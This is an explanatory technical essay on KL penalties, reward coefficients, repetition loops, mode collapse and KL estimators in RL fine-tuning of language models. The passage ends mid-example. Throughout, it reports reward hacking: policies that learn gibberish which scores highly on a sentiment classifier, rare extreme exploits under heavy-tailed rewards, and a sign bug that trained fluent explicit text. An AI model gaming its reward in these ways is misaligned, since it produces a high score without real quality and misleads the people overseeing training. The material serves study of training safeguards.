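# KL penalties, KL estimators and rollout sampling in reinforcement learning of language models: keeping the text readable

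## What the KL penalty is and what it guards against

The KL penalty is a term that developers subtract from the reward when they train a language model by reinforcement learning. It measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy, usually the model as it was when training began, so larger moves reduce the reward more. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, after the two mathematicians who introduced the measure. Developers use the penalty because reinforcement learning can raise the reward without keeping the model's text readable.

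A language model takes text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. GPT-2, the OpenAI model used in some of the early experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. To write a response, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It stops when it draws a special end-of-text token or reaches a length limit.

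### One training step

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, written π. At each step, the policy receives a prompt, x, and generates a response, y, called a rollout. A scoring procedure assigns the pair a numerical reward, r(x, y). The trainer, the part of the system that computes gradients, then adjusts the model's weights to make tokens from high-scoring rollouts more probable and tokens from low-scoring rollouts less probable. The adjusted model receives the next batch of prompts.

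In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 write 24-token continuations of book excerpts that were 32 to 64 tokens long. They scored about two million continuations per run, in batches of 1,024.

This loop trains the model without showing it correct responses. That is attractive because, for many tasks, scoring an answer is easier than writing one. But the score is then the only information about quality that reaches the weights, so if it ignores grammar, nothing else in the loop keeps the text grammatical.

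### What the score alone produces

Ziegler and colleagues tried this with an artificial reward from a classifier trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. They rewarded the policy according to the classifier's confidence that a continuation was positive. Without a penalty, the policy continued a love scene, a quarrel and a conversation about an exploded aircraft with the same line: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Before training, the model had continued the aircraft passage with something a person might write, about a character who "simply didn't hear me coming".

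The gibberish scored about +8.0 on the classifier's log-odds scale, which corresponds to 99.97% positive, so the optimization did find strings that the classifier rated as extremely positive.

This happened mostly because there are so many possible strings. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^113 different continuations of 24 tokens, and only a tiny fraction of them are readable English. The classifier was trained on product reviews, which put no real constraint on its output for strings unlike any review. Among so many strings, some will get extremely high scores, and two million scored attempts were enough to find them.

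In a second run, Ziegler and colleagues added an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the probabilities spread out. The output became more varied but no more readable, with fragments such as "Love this ride instantly tightly" and the names Liam and Chloe scattered about, and it scored just as well. The problem was therefore not merely that the policy had collapsed onto one high-scoring line. These few samples from one toy reward can't show how often training goes this way, but they do show how unreadable text can become while still scoring well.

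In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) rewarded chatbots for signs of a good conversation, such as positive sentiment from the user, longer chats and asking questions. The bot trained to maximize reward alone asked a question every turn and used all 30 tokens available to it, with phrases like "where did you say to me?" Human raters gave it 2.36 out of 7 for fluency, while bots trained with a KL penalty got between 3.24 and 3.73. According to a footnote, the penalized bots drew better reactions from users than the original model did, but not better quality ratings. So the penalty prevented damage, but the reward was too crude to add much.

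Practitioners can recognize what is commonly called degenerate text by several symptoms. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, part of the documentation for a widely used open training library, mentions floods of exclamation marks or emojis and, at worst, patterns unrelated to natural language. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds repeated text, switches between languages and stray special characters.

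### Log-probabilities, entropy and reverse KL

The frozen copy is the reference model, π_ref. We can compare it with the policy using a made-up vocabulary of four tokens. After the words "The soup was", suppose the reference model gives "hot" a probability of 0.40, "cold" 0.40, the end-of-text token 0.15 and "purple" 0.05. After some training, the policy gives the same four tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10.

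A token's log-probability is the natural logarithm of its probability. It is measured in nats, and a difference of one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72, in probability. The entropy of a distribution measures how spread out the choices are. It is the average of minus the log-probability over tokens drawn from the distribution. The policy here has an entropy of 1.21 nats. Four equally likely tokens would give 1.39 nats, and a certain choice would give zero.

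The log-ratio of a token is log π minus log π_ref. For "hot" it is 0.22, for "cold" −0.47, for the end of text 0 and for "purple" 0.69. Average these over tokens drawn from the policy, so that each counts in proportion to the policy's own probability for it, and the result is the reverse KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = 0.50 × 0.22 + 0.25 × (−0.47) + 0.15 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.69 ≈ 0.06 nats

A single log-ratio can be negative, as it is for "cold", but the full average is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

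The KL is called "reverse" because its samples come from the policy. Forward KL instead averages log(π_ref/π) over text from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives "purple" a probability of one in ten thousand, and the policy raises it to one in ten and shrinks the probabilities of the other tokens in proportion. Reverse KL is then 0.60 nats and forward KL is 0.10. If "purple" were a hundred times rarer in the reference model, reverse KL would rise to 1.06 nats, while forward KL would barely change. Reverse KL is the better guard against gibberish because the penalty needs to respond when the policy writes things that the original model would almost never write.

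### The objective

With these pieces the standard objective fits on one line. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts and over responses drawn from the policy, and β, the KL coefficient, sets how much reward a nat of divergence costs.

Nobody can compute that KL term by listing all possible responses. But a model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it, and logarithms turn products into sums. Write s_t for the prompt plus everything before position t:

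log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) = Σ_t [ log π(y_t | s_t) − log π_ref(y_t | s_t) ]

The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. To compute it, the trainer runs both models over the finished rollout and subtracts the reference model's log-probability for each token from the policy's. If a response has three tokens with log-ratios of 0.223, −0.470 and 0.693, the sum is 0.446 nats, so the policy is e^0.446, or about 1.56, times as likely as the reference model to produce that response. At a β of 0.05, the value in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), the penalty is 0.022 points of reward. One rollout gives only a noisy estimate of the average log-ratio, and practitioners choose between several estimators, k1, k2 and k3, to make better use of each rollout.

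In a common setup, the score is added once, at the last token, while each token has its own part of the KL penalty. *Back to Basics* (2024) describes this setup, in which the KL part is the whole reward for every token before the end-of-text token. A policy that drifts into nonsense halfway through a response is therefore penalized at the tokens where it drifts.

How does a tax on log-ratios keep text fluent? The cleanest answer comes from the policy that would maximize the objective exactly, which Ziegler and colleagues write as

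π_opt(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The ideal policy reweights the reference model's probabilities by score. Suppose the reference model gives a readable continuation a log-probability of −50 nats and a string of gibberish −200. With β at 0.1, which Ziegler and colleagues used for summarizing news articles, the gibberish would have to score 0.1 × 150 = 15 points higher than the readable text for the ideal policy to produce the two equally often. They had scaled their learned rewards to a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's output, so that is a difference of 15 standard deviations. At 0.03, their setting for summaries of Reddit posts, 4.5 points would be enough. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes β as a price on movement away from the reference model, which seems right, because gibberish is penalized but never forbidden unless the reference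 model gives it a probability of exactly zero, and language models hardly ever do that. Real training also stops short of the ideal policy. Ziegler and colleagues measured a sizeable gap after two million continuations, and longer training largely closed it.

The formula for reverse KL also explains why the entropy bonus failed. Splitting the logarithm separates the penalty into two terms. The first rewards the policy for high entropy, and the second rewards it for choosing tokens that are probable under the reference model. The entropy bonus supplied only the first term, and the output was varied gibberish. The second term is what makes the text readable, but the first is still useful because with the second alone, the best policy would always give the same response to a given prompt.

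*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for including the term, which match this split fairly well. The term keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the summaries close to those on which the reward model was trained, where its scores are meaningful. Ziegler and colleagues had a third reason, specific to their style tasks. They asked people to judge only style, and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic.

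The KL penalty keeps the language natural but has very little to do with whether the content is good, as a bug described in "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" showed. A code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training favoured the worst-rated text while still pulling the model towards natural language. Raters had been told to mark sexually explicit text very low. Overnight, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, fluently and whatever the prompt.

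### Temperature, top-k, top-p and minimum length

So far, every rollout token has been sampled directly from the policy's probabilities. Generation software has several settings that change this. The sampler, μ, is the distribution that the tokens actually come from.

Temperature rescales the whole distribution. The model's raw outputs are scores called logits, and the software divides them by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities. A T below 1 favours the likely tokens and a T above 1 flattens the distribution. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A minimum length blocks the end-of-text token until the response is long enough. After any of the last three, the software rescales the surviving probabilities to add up to 1. Applied to the policy's distribution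 for the soup, the settings give these rounded values:

| Setting | hot | cold | end of text | purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sampling, T = 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| T = 2 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Minimum length not yet reached | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.12 |

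These conveniences are harmless for someone who just wants a good answer, but they matter in training because reverse KL is an average over text sampled from the policy. If the rollouts come from a truncated sampler while the trainer computes log-ratios from the full distribution, the average is no longer a KL divergence and can even be negative.

The early OpenAI work avoided the mismatch. Ziegler and colleagues wanted a lower temperature for better samples, so they divided the initial model's logits by T, which gave the sampler, policy and reference model the same temperature. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a line-by-line reproduction of their code, confirms that the original code sampled from the entire vocabulary, with no top-k or top-p truncation.

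### Human preferences, checked answers and stale rollouts

Rewards for language models come mainly from two sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, and a reward model trained on their choices scores new ones. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains an additional network to predict the reward still to come and credits tokens by how much the outcome exceeds that prediction. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, a program checks the response, for example by comparing a final answer with the known solution. Most people associate this approach with GRPO, an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that doesn't use a prediction network. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question, 64 in the original experiments. To calculate the credit for each response, it subtracts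 the group's average score from the response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

These pairings are habits. *Tulu 3* trained on verifiable rewards with PPO, and *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO with learned reward models.

An update is on-policy when the rollouts come from the same weights that it changes. Generating text is slow, so systems often produce a large batch and take several gradient steps on it. From the second step onwards, the rollouts come from a slightly older policy, π_old, and the updates are off-policy. PPO and GRPO correct for this by weighting each token by the importance ratio, π/π_old, and they clip that ratio to limit how far a single batch can push the policy.

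π_old and π_ref are easy to confuse because both are earlier versions of the model and both appear in ratios. π_old changes with every batch, while π_ref usually stays fixed. Clipping limits the size of each step, but a policy can still end up writing gibberish after a thousand steps within that limit. Only the comparison with π_ref measures how far the policy has moved in total.

### Where the penalty came from

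The idea comes from control theory, where KL control is the study of agents that maximize a reward while staying close to some prior behaviour. Todorov, Kappen, Rawlik and others worked out its mathematics between 2007 and 2012. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) brought it to neural networks that generate sequences. It used a frozen copy of a network trained on data as the prior, whereas earlier methods had used the previous version of the policy or a uniform distribution.

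Their main experiment used a small recurrent network trained on 30,000 songs to generate melodies. In its output, 63% of notes fell in stretches of excessive repetition. Rewards based on rules of music theory brought that to almost zero. When the team trained on the rules alone, the average log-probability of the new melodies under a frozen copy of the original network fell to −3.65 nats a note, a probability of about 0.026. A uniform guess among the network's 38 possible actions would give each note the same probability. The networks trained with the prior kept higher log-probabilities throughout, and listeners preferred their melodies to those of the original.

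The 2019 dialogue experiment applied the method to chatbots. The same year, Ziegler and colleagues, who cite both papers, applied it to a large pretrained model with human preferences as the reward. Stiennon and colleagues used a model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries as their reference, so the penalty kept the policy close to a model that could already summarise competently. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, set the template for RLHF, which was to fine-tune on demonstrations, train a reward model, and then run PPO with a KL penalty on every token.

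Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use the KL penalty as of 2026, while many other regularizers were used in one model and dropped by the next. Researchers agree less about using the penalty with verifiable rewards. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats the KL-regularized objective as standard, but notes that some recent methods omit the penalty so that the policy can move further from the reference model. It also notes that other work reports that a carefully designed penalty improves reasoning and stabilizes training.

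## Setting the strength of the penalty, and what it cannot prevent

The KL coefficient β determines which policy training aims at, so we choose β by working out what that policy looks like. The formula quoted earlier from Ziegler and colleagues describes this policy, and its derivation takes a few lines. Lambert gives a similar derivation in *Regularization*, a chapter of his textbook.

### Deriving the optimal policy

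Take a single prompt, x. Dividing the objective by β doesn't change which policy is best, so training looks for the π that maximizes

E[ r(x, y)/β + log π_ref(y | x) − log π(y | x) ]

with y drawn from π. Now build a new distribution. Multiply the reference probability of every response by exp(r/β), then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

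Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

Taking logarithms of the first line gives r/β + log π_ref = log π* + log Z. Substitute that into the objective and it becomes

log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, so training can change only the KL term. That term is smallest only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that training with a KL penalty amounts to copying a target distribution, which the reward, the reference model and β fix in advance. If the target contains gibberish, better optimization only makes the model produce it sooner.

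Z is a sum over every possible response, but it cancels when we compare two of them, a and b:

log[ π*(a)/π*(b) ] = log π_ref(a) − log π_ref(b) + ( r(a) − r(b) )/β

### A fluent answer against a gibberish string

Suppose a fluent answer has a reference log-probability of −60 nats and a reward of 2, while a gibberish string has −300 nats and a reward of 10. The fluent answer's log-probability is 240 nats higher, but the gibberish has a reward 8 points higher, which is worth 8/β nats. These differences cancel at β = 8/240, or about 0.033.

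| β | Reward advantage of the gibberish, in nats | Likelier under π* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 | fluent answer, by 160 nats |
| 0.05 | 160 | fluent answer, by 80 nats |
| 0.04 | 200 | fluent answer, by 40 nats |
| 0.033 | 240 | neither |
| 0.03 | 267 | gibberish, by 27 nats |
| 0.02 | 400 | gibberish, by 160 nats |

The switch from fluent text to gibberish is abrupt. At a coefficient of 0.04 the fluent answer is e^40 times more common than the gibberish, while at 0.03 the gibberish is nearly 400 billion times more common. Above the threshold, the fluent answer stays more common because the penalty on 240 nats is larger than the 8 extra points of reward.

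GX-Chen and colleagues checked the same arithmetic on a toy problem. One group of outputs had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of about −4.05, and another had a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of about −5.95. By the formula, the group with the higher probability under the trained policy should switch at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. In their training runs, it switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

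Comparing only two strings, though, overstates how well the penalty works, because there are so many ways to write gibberish. If 10^50 different strings each had a reference log-probability of −300 nats and a reward of 10, their combined reference log-probability would be about −185 nats. As a group, they would overtake the single fluent answer once β fell to 0.064, almost twice the earlier threshold. Fluent answers also come in many versions, which has the opposite effect. The outcome therefore depends on the total probability the reference model gives to each kind of text.

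A β below the threshold permits gibberish but doesn't guarantee that a run will produce it. A policy that starts as a copy of the reference model will in practice never sample a particular string with a log-probability of −300. It can only learn to produce such a string through intermediate texts, each a little stranger and a little better rewarded than the last. However, Ziegler and colleagues' unpenalized run produced gibberish within two million samples, which suggests that this obstacle offers little protection.

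### Choosing a fixed β

The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every score has the same effect on π* as halving β, which is one reason to be wary of copying β from another recipe.

The early OpenAI projects used rewards on roughly similar scales. For InstructGPT, the researchers plotted human ratings against β and found the best results at around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor results at both 0 and 2. Even with ordinary pretraining text mixed into the training, the penalty still needed careful tuning, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI researchers generally picked β "in an ad-hoc way" to land in a range of KL that seemed reasonable, and settled on 0.02 for most runs.

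With a verifiable reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is possible to do better than that. The formula for π* multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). If the reference model answers a question correctly with probability p and the developer wants the policy to do so with probability q, then

β = 1 / ( log[q/(1 − q)] − log[p/(1 − p)] )

For a question that the reference model gets right 20% of the time, a target of 95% calls for a β of about 0.23. The resulting optimum is close to the reference model. Even a policy that is always right can have a divergence of only log(1/0.2), or 1.6 nats, if it excludes the reference model's wrong answers and keeps the right ones in their original proportions.

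In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) derives formulas linking β to a target rate of valid answers, and shows that as β shrinks toward zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference model restricted to correct answers. With β at zero, every policy that always answers correctly is equally good, whether its working is fluent or garbled. Suppose a fluent solution and a garbled one are both correct, with the 240-nat gap from before. Any positive β leaves the fluent one e^240 times likelier at the optimum. I think this is a better argument for a small penalty than the usual appeal to stability.

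In theory, then, the size of the coefficient hardly matters as long as it isn't zero, but a real run stops short of the optimum, so a tiny β has only a tiny effect. The penalty can also hold back the reward. *Kevin* (2025) trained a model to write code for graphics processors, and added a KL term with a coefficient of 0.001 because the outputs were becoming nonsensical and repetitive. The reward then levelled off, whereas it had kept rising without the term. Removing the term and aggressively clipping the size of the gradients instead worked in that setting. This was one comparison on one task, but similar results are common enough that many reasoning recipes set β to zero, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes.

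Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tried much higher values, from 0.05 to 1, when training models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics. This thousandfold spread arises partly because systems differ in how they estimate the KL and where they put the estimate, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

### Letting β adjust itself

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose the KL they wanted and let the program find the price. After measuring the current KL, the controller computes a relative error and limits it to 20% either way:

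e_t = clip( (KL_t − KL_target)/KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

It then adjusts the coefficient:

β_(t+1) = β_t · (1 + K · e_t), with K = 0.1

Suppose the target is 6 nats and the policy has reached 9. The relative error is 0.5, the clip reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. At 6.3 nats the error is 0.05 and β rises by only 0.5%. Because no update can raise β by more than 2%, doubling it takes at least 35 updates, or about 36,000 continuations at one update per batch of 1,024. A policy that drifts quickly can therefore stay above the target for quite a while before β is large enough to pull it back. Slow adjustment is also useful, because the KL measured on one batch is noisy.

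The controller moves the KL towards the target from below as well as from above. When the KL is below the target, the controller lowers β until the policy moves further from the reference model, even if the policy has nothing more to learn from the reward. A developer who only wants a ceiling on the KL should set a minimum for β.

Ziegler and colleagues used KL targets of 6 nats for descriptive continuations and 10 for positive ones. They also plotted reward against KL for a smaller model, and found that allowing more divergence raised the reward but made the text less natural. Somebody has to read samples to choose a point on that curve, because no point is correct in itself.

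### The 0 to 10 range and long responses

In a guide to its training library, Hugging Face advises users to keep the KL between 0 and 10 if they want the text to stay close to the reference model's. The guide's example settings limit a response to 32 new tokens, so 10 nats over a full-length response averages 0.31 nats a token. Ziegler and colleagues' 10 nats over 24 tokens averages 0.42 nats a token.

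A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it answers. A limit of 10 nats on the whole response then allows only 0.001 nats a token, and a harmless change of style, such as a slight preference for shorter sentences, could use that up. At 0.02 nats a token, such a change would total 200 nats. Scaling the limit with length can make it too loose, because 0.31 nats a token would allow 3,100 nats over the whole response, enough for long stretches of gibberish. Twenty garbled tokens at 10 nats each also total 200 nats, so neither the total nor the average distinguishes them from the harmless change. For long responses, it therefore makes sense to look at where the large log-ratios fall.

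Whatever the length of the responses, 10 nats is enough for a policy that only selects from the reference model's own responses to keep one in 22,000 and discard the rest. Hardly any task needs more selection than that, so a policy at 200 nats has changed how it writes, for better or worse, and hasn't merely become better at picking answers.

### Why loops are cheap

All of this assumes that text which reads badly is text the reference model finds improbable. Repetition loops break the assumption.

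When a policy is almost certain to write one particular response, its own log-probability for each token is close to zero, so the log-ratio is about equal to the reference model's log-probability with the sign reversed. Suppose the response starts with 20 ordinary tokens that add 3 nats each, or 60 nats, and then repeats a phrase for another 80 tokens. By then the reference model also gives the phrase a very high probability, so each repeated token adds only 0.05 nats. The whole loop adds 4 nats, which brings the total to 64. At a β of 0.1, an extra reward of 0.4 is enough to offset the penalty for the loop. The penalty for 80 fresh tokens at 3 nats each would have been 24.

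The figure of 0.05 nats is, if anything, too high. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) fed a 750-million-parameter model the same sentence repeatedly and recorded the probability of each token. After one repetition, more than 90% of the tokens had become more probable, and the probabilities kept rising with further repetitions until they reached a ceiling. They rose faster and higher for sentences that were likely to begin with than for strings of random words. The loops that form most easily therefore consist of good sentences, which makes them harder for the penalty to prevent. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of the final "A" from 0.03 to almost 1, which cuts the penalty on it from 3.5 nats to nearly zero.

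Recent models behave the same way. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, measured eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They report log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of continuing the loop to the probability of leaving it. After 200 repetitions, each model's median was between 6 and 18. Log-odds of 6 correspond to 0.0025 nats a token, so a thousand tokens of repetition add up to 2.5 nats. These are medians, and a phrase may contain one or two tokens where leaving the loop is easier, but the order of magnitude is clear enough.

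Raising β is a poor remedy for repetition. A tenfold increase raises the penalty for the 80-token loop from 0.4 points to 4, but it also makes the penalty ten times as large for anything useful that the policy might learn. Penalizing repetition directly is simpler. *T1* (2025), a recipe for training reasoning models, replaces the reward with −1 whenever a response contains repeated phrases, runs too long, mixes languages or includes garbled characters. Its developers also had to filter out fluent text that made little sense, which rules about repetition don't catch. *MiroMind-M1* (2025), an open model for mathematics, was trained without a KL term but used a repetition score between 0 and 1 that is higher the earlier the repetition begins. Training a 7-billion-parameter model was steadier with the score.

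### Rare responses with enormous rewards

A policy can also fail while most of what it writes stays the same. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the measured reward U into the real quality of a response V and an error X. They asked whether a small KL guarantees that a high U comes with a high V. The answer depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger.

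A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding some value x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. For a reward distribution with a heavy tail and a finite mean, they prove that some policy achieves an average reward as high as you like at a KL as close to zero as you like. The proof constructs one. Choose a very high reward, t, and raise the total probability of all responses that score above it to c/t. Those responses now add at least about c to the average reward, and the KL is roughly

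(c/t) · log[ (c/t) / P(U > t) ]

Let c be 5, and suppose the reference model exceeds a reward of t with probability 1/t³. At t = 1,000, the reference model produces such a response once in a billion and the new policy once in 200, which gives a KL of about 0.07 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the new policy's average reward is still about 5 points higher than the reference model's, but the KL has dropped to 0.00015 nats. If the tail were exponential, with a probability of e^(−t), the KL would stay near 5 nats however large t became. The penalty therefore works as intended when the reward is light-tailed, because a limit on the KL then also limits the average reward, and any gain vanishes as the KL goes to zero.

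Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models under two further conditions. Adding a token must have a predictable effect on the text, and the reward must depend only on the finished response. Ordinary RLHF satisfies both. If the measured reward has a heavy tail and real quality has a light one, the measured reward can grow without limit as the KL shrinks to zero, while real quality ends up no better than the reference model's.

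The condition about tails is much harder to meet. No reward on texts of limited length can strictly have a heavy tail, because the number of texts is finite and one of them has the highest score. But scores can still look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach, and that is what matters in practice. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and one of them also on 16,000 texts from a chat model. The distribution for one reward model on random tokens was ambiguous, and the others looked approximately normal, which means light-tailed.

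They also searched for adversarial inputs. The best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 nats under the chat model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of average reward, which is very little for so large a KL. The search covered a minute fraction of the possible texts, so it can't rule out worse ones. Rewards of 0 or 1 can't produce the effect, because they are bounded.

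Even where the tail is heavy, the theorem proves only that the bad policies exist. Other policies also score well, and Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed β would more likely let both the reward and the KL grow. They are more worried about methods that hold the KL at a target, such as Ziegler and colleagues' controller. Once the KL reaches the target, the policy can still raise the average reward by making its rare exploits more extreme and letting the quality of its other outputs decline.

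Light tails aren't a full guarantee either. The theorem that quality grows without limit as β goes to zero requires the error to be independent of the quality, and Kwa and colleagues say that this seems to be false in practice. In one of their examples, quality follows a normal distribution, and the scores are exactly right for very good and very bad responses but noisy for mediocre ones. The errors average zero at every level of quality, and their tails are light. But among responses with extremely high scores, the average quality is no better than among responses in general, because mediocre responses with large positive errors are far more common than excellent responses. They conclude that KL regularization alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

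### A flawed reference model

The penalty discourages departures from the reference model's habits, including the bad ones. Suppose 5% of the reference model's correct answers switch into another language halfway through, and the reward only checks the final answer. At the optimum, two responses with equal rewards have the same relative probability as under the reference model, so 5% of correct answers still switch languages, whatever the value of β.

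If the scorer deducts a point for switching, the share of answers that switch depends on β, and a stronger KL penalty preserves more of the switching. The share falls only to 1.9% with β at 1, but to about two in a million with β at 0.1. The music-theory rewards in *Sequence Tutor* likewise had to counteract the prior to remove the melody network's repetition.

A KL penalty won't correct loops that the reference model already produces. When Chen and Wang sampled from Qwen3-4B, an open model, at temperature 1 and without truncation, 24 of 360 structured outputs such as tables and lists repeated themselves until they hit the 3,000-token limit. None of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs did. A policy identical to that Qwen model would have a KL of zero and would loop just as often. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), looping had become less severe as models grew and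 their instruction data improved, but it has returned in reasoning models, whose training texts are full of backtracking. Developers who start from a reasoning model should check it for loops before using it as the reference. Replacing the reference partway through training, as some recipes do, carries the same risk, because the new reference will have any flaws the policy has developed by then.

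Keeping the policy close to the reference model also works against good responses that the reference model rarely writes. *SAGE* (2026), a method for encouraging exploration, starts from the observation that reverse KL sharpens the reference model's favourite patterns and suppresses unlikely ones. A clear explanation in an unusual style is at the same disadvantage as a garbled one with the same log-probability under the reference model.

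### Mode collapse

A policy can also write fluently but lose its variety. In mode collapse, the policy concentrates on one kind of answer when several would be just as good. A language model is flexible enough to match a distribution with two peaks, so it makes sense to check whether π* has both. Many people blame the reverse KL because it is known as "mode seeking", but GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this reputation comes from fitting simple distributions, such as a single bell curve, to data with two peaks.

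A KL penalty often doesn't keep a model's answers varied. Suppose the reference model finds two answers equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1. At a β of 0.001, a common setting, the optimal policy's log-probabilities for them differ by 100 nats, which makes the better answer about 10^43 times likelier than the other. If the rewards are equal, the policy keeps the reference model's preference, so an answer that starts out a thousand times rarer than the other stays a thousand times rarer. Lowering β doesn't change that ratio.

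*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to prove the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, provided the reference model gives every answer some probability, because then the optimal policy does too. Both conclusions follow from the same mathematics. But an answer with a probability of 10^(−43), though possible, will never be sampled in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues count a policy as diverse only if all the high-reward answers have a high probability, which is the useful definition for anyone who cares about what the model actually writes.

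The title *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, however, puts too much of the blame on the penalty. When the reference model gives the answers equal probability, a higher β spreads the policy over more of them, including some poor ones. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximizing average reward, which the KL term only counteracts. The abstract of the first paper's ICLR 2026 version also makes a weaker claim than its title, that common settings "tend to" produce a concentrated target.

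GX-Chen and colleagues tested the idea by asking Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, for a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if the format was right. Across a range of β values and seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the original model preferred. Their theory predicts less collapse than this, because with equal rewards the optimal policy should keep the original proportions of 1s and 2s, and no run should settle on 2. Chance must have played a part. If a policy happens to sample one answer more often, training reinforces that answer more often, and a weak penalty doesn't correct the imbalance.

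Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that all good answers become equally likely under π*. In each batch it takes every response above a quality threshold and picks the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor, z. Each of the others, y, then receives the reward

r(z) + β · ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

The bonus exactly offsets the reference model's preference for the anchor. In the integer task, many runs with MARA learned to give 1s and 2s about equally often. The results were less decisive on open-ended chat with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The reverse-KL version scored 1.45 on a separate reward model and GRPO scored 1.32, both with standard errors of about 0.1. Its responses varied more in wording than GRPO's but slightly less in meaning.

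MARA can make text less readable because, among responses above the threshold, it cancels the preference that keeps text fluent. If the fluent answer and the gibberish string from the earlier example both passed the check, then at a β of 0.1 MARA would give the gibberish a bonus of 24 points, and the optimal policy would write the two equally often. MARA's safety therefore depends on the check that decides which responses count as good, and checking only the final answer is not enough.

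## Estimating the KL divergence from sampled tokens

We can't compute the KL divergence between two language models by listing every possible response, because there are far too many, and algebra doesn't help much either. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) notes that fast exact methods exist for a few special cases, such as deterministic finite-state machines, but the problem is hard even for non-deterministic ones, which are far simpler than neural networks.

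Trainers therefore estimate the KL from rollouts, either by averaging the log-ratios of whole responses or by treating each position separately. Each position has a next-token KL, which is the KL between the two models' distributions over the next token given the text so far. The KL between the distributions over whole responses equals the sum of these next-token KLs along a response, averaged over responses drawn from the policy. Shah and colleagues note that common training libraries add up one estimate per token.

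This reduces the task to estimating the KL between two next-token distributions from the single token that the sampler happened to draw.

### Three formulas

The standard formulas come from a short note by the lead author of PPO, Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*. Write r = π_ref/π for the sampled token, so that −log r is the log-ratio. Then

k1 = −log r

k2 = (log r)²/2

k3 = r − 1 − log r

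Consider a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference model gives them 0.5 each. The true KL is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or 0.193 nats. For A, r is 0.625, and for B it is 2.5, which gives these values:

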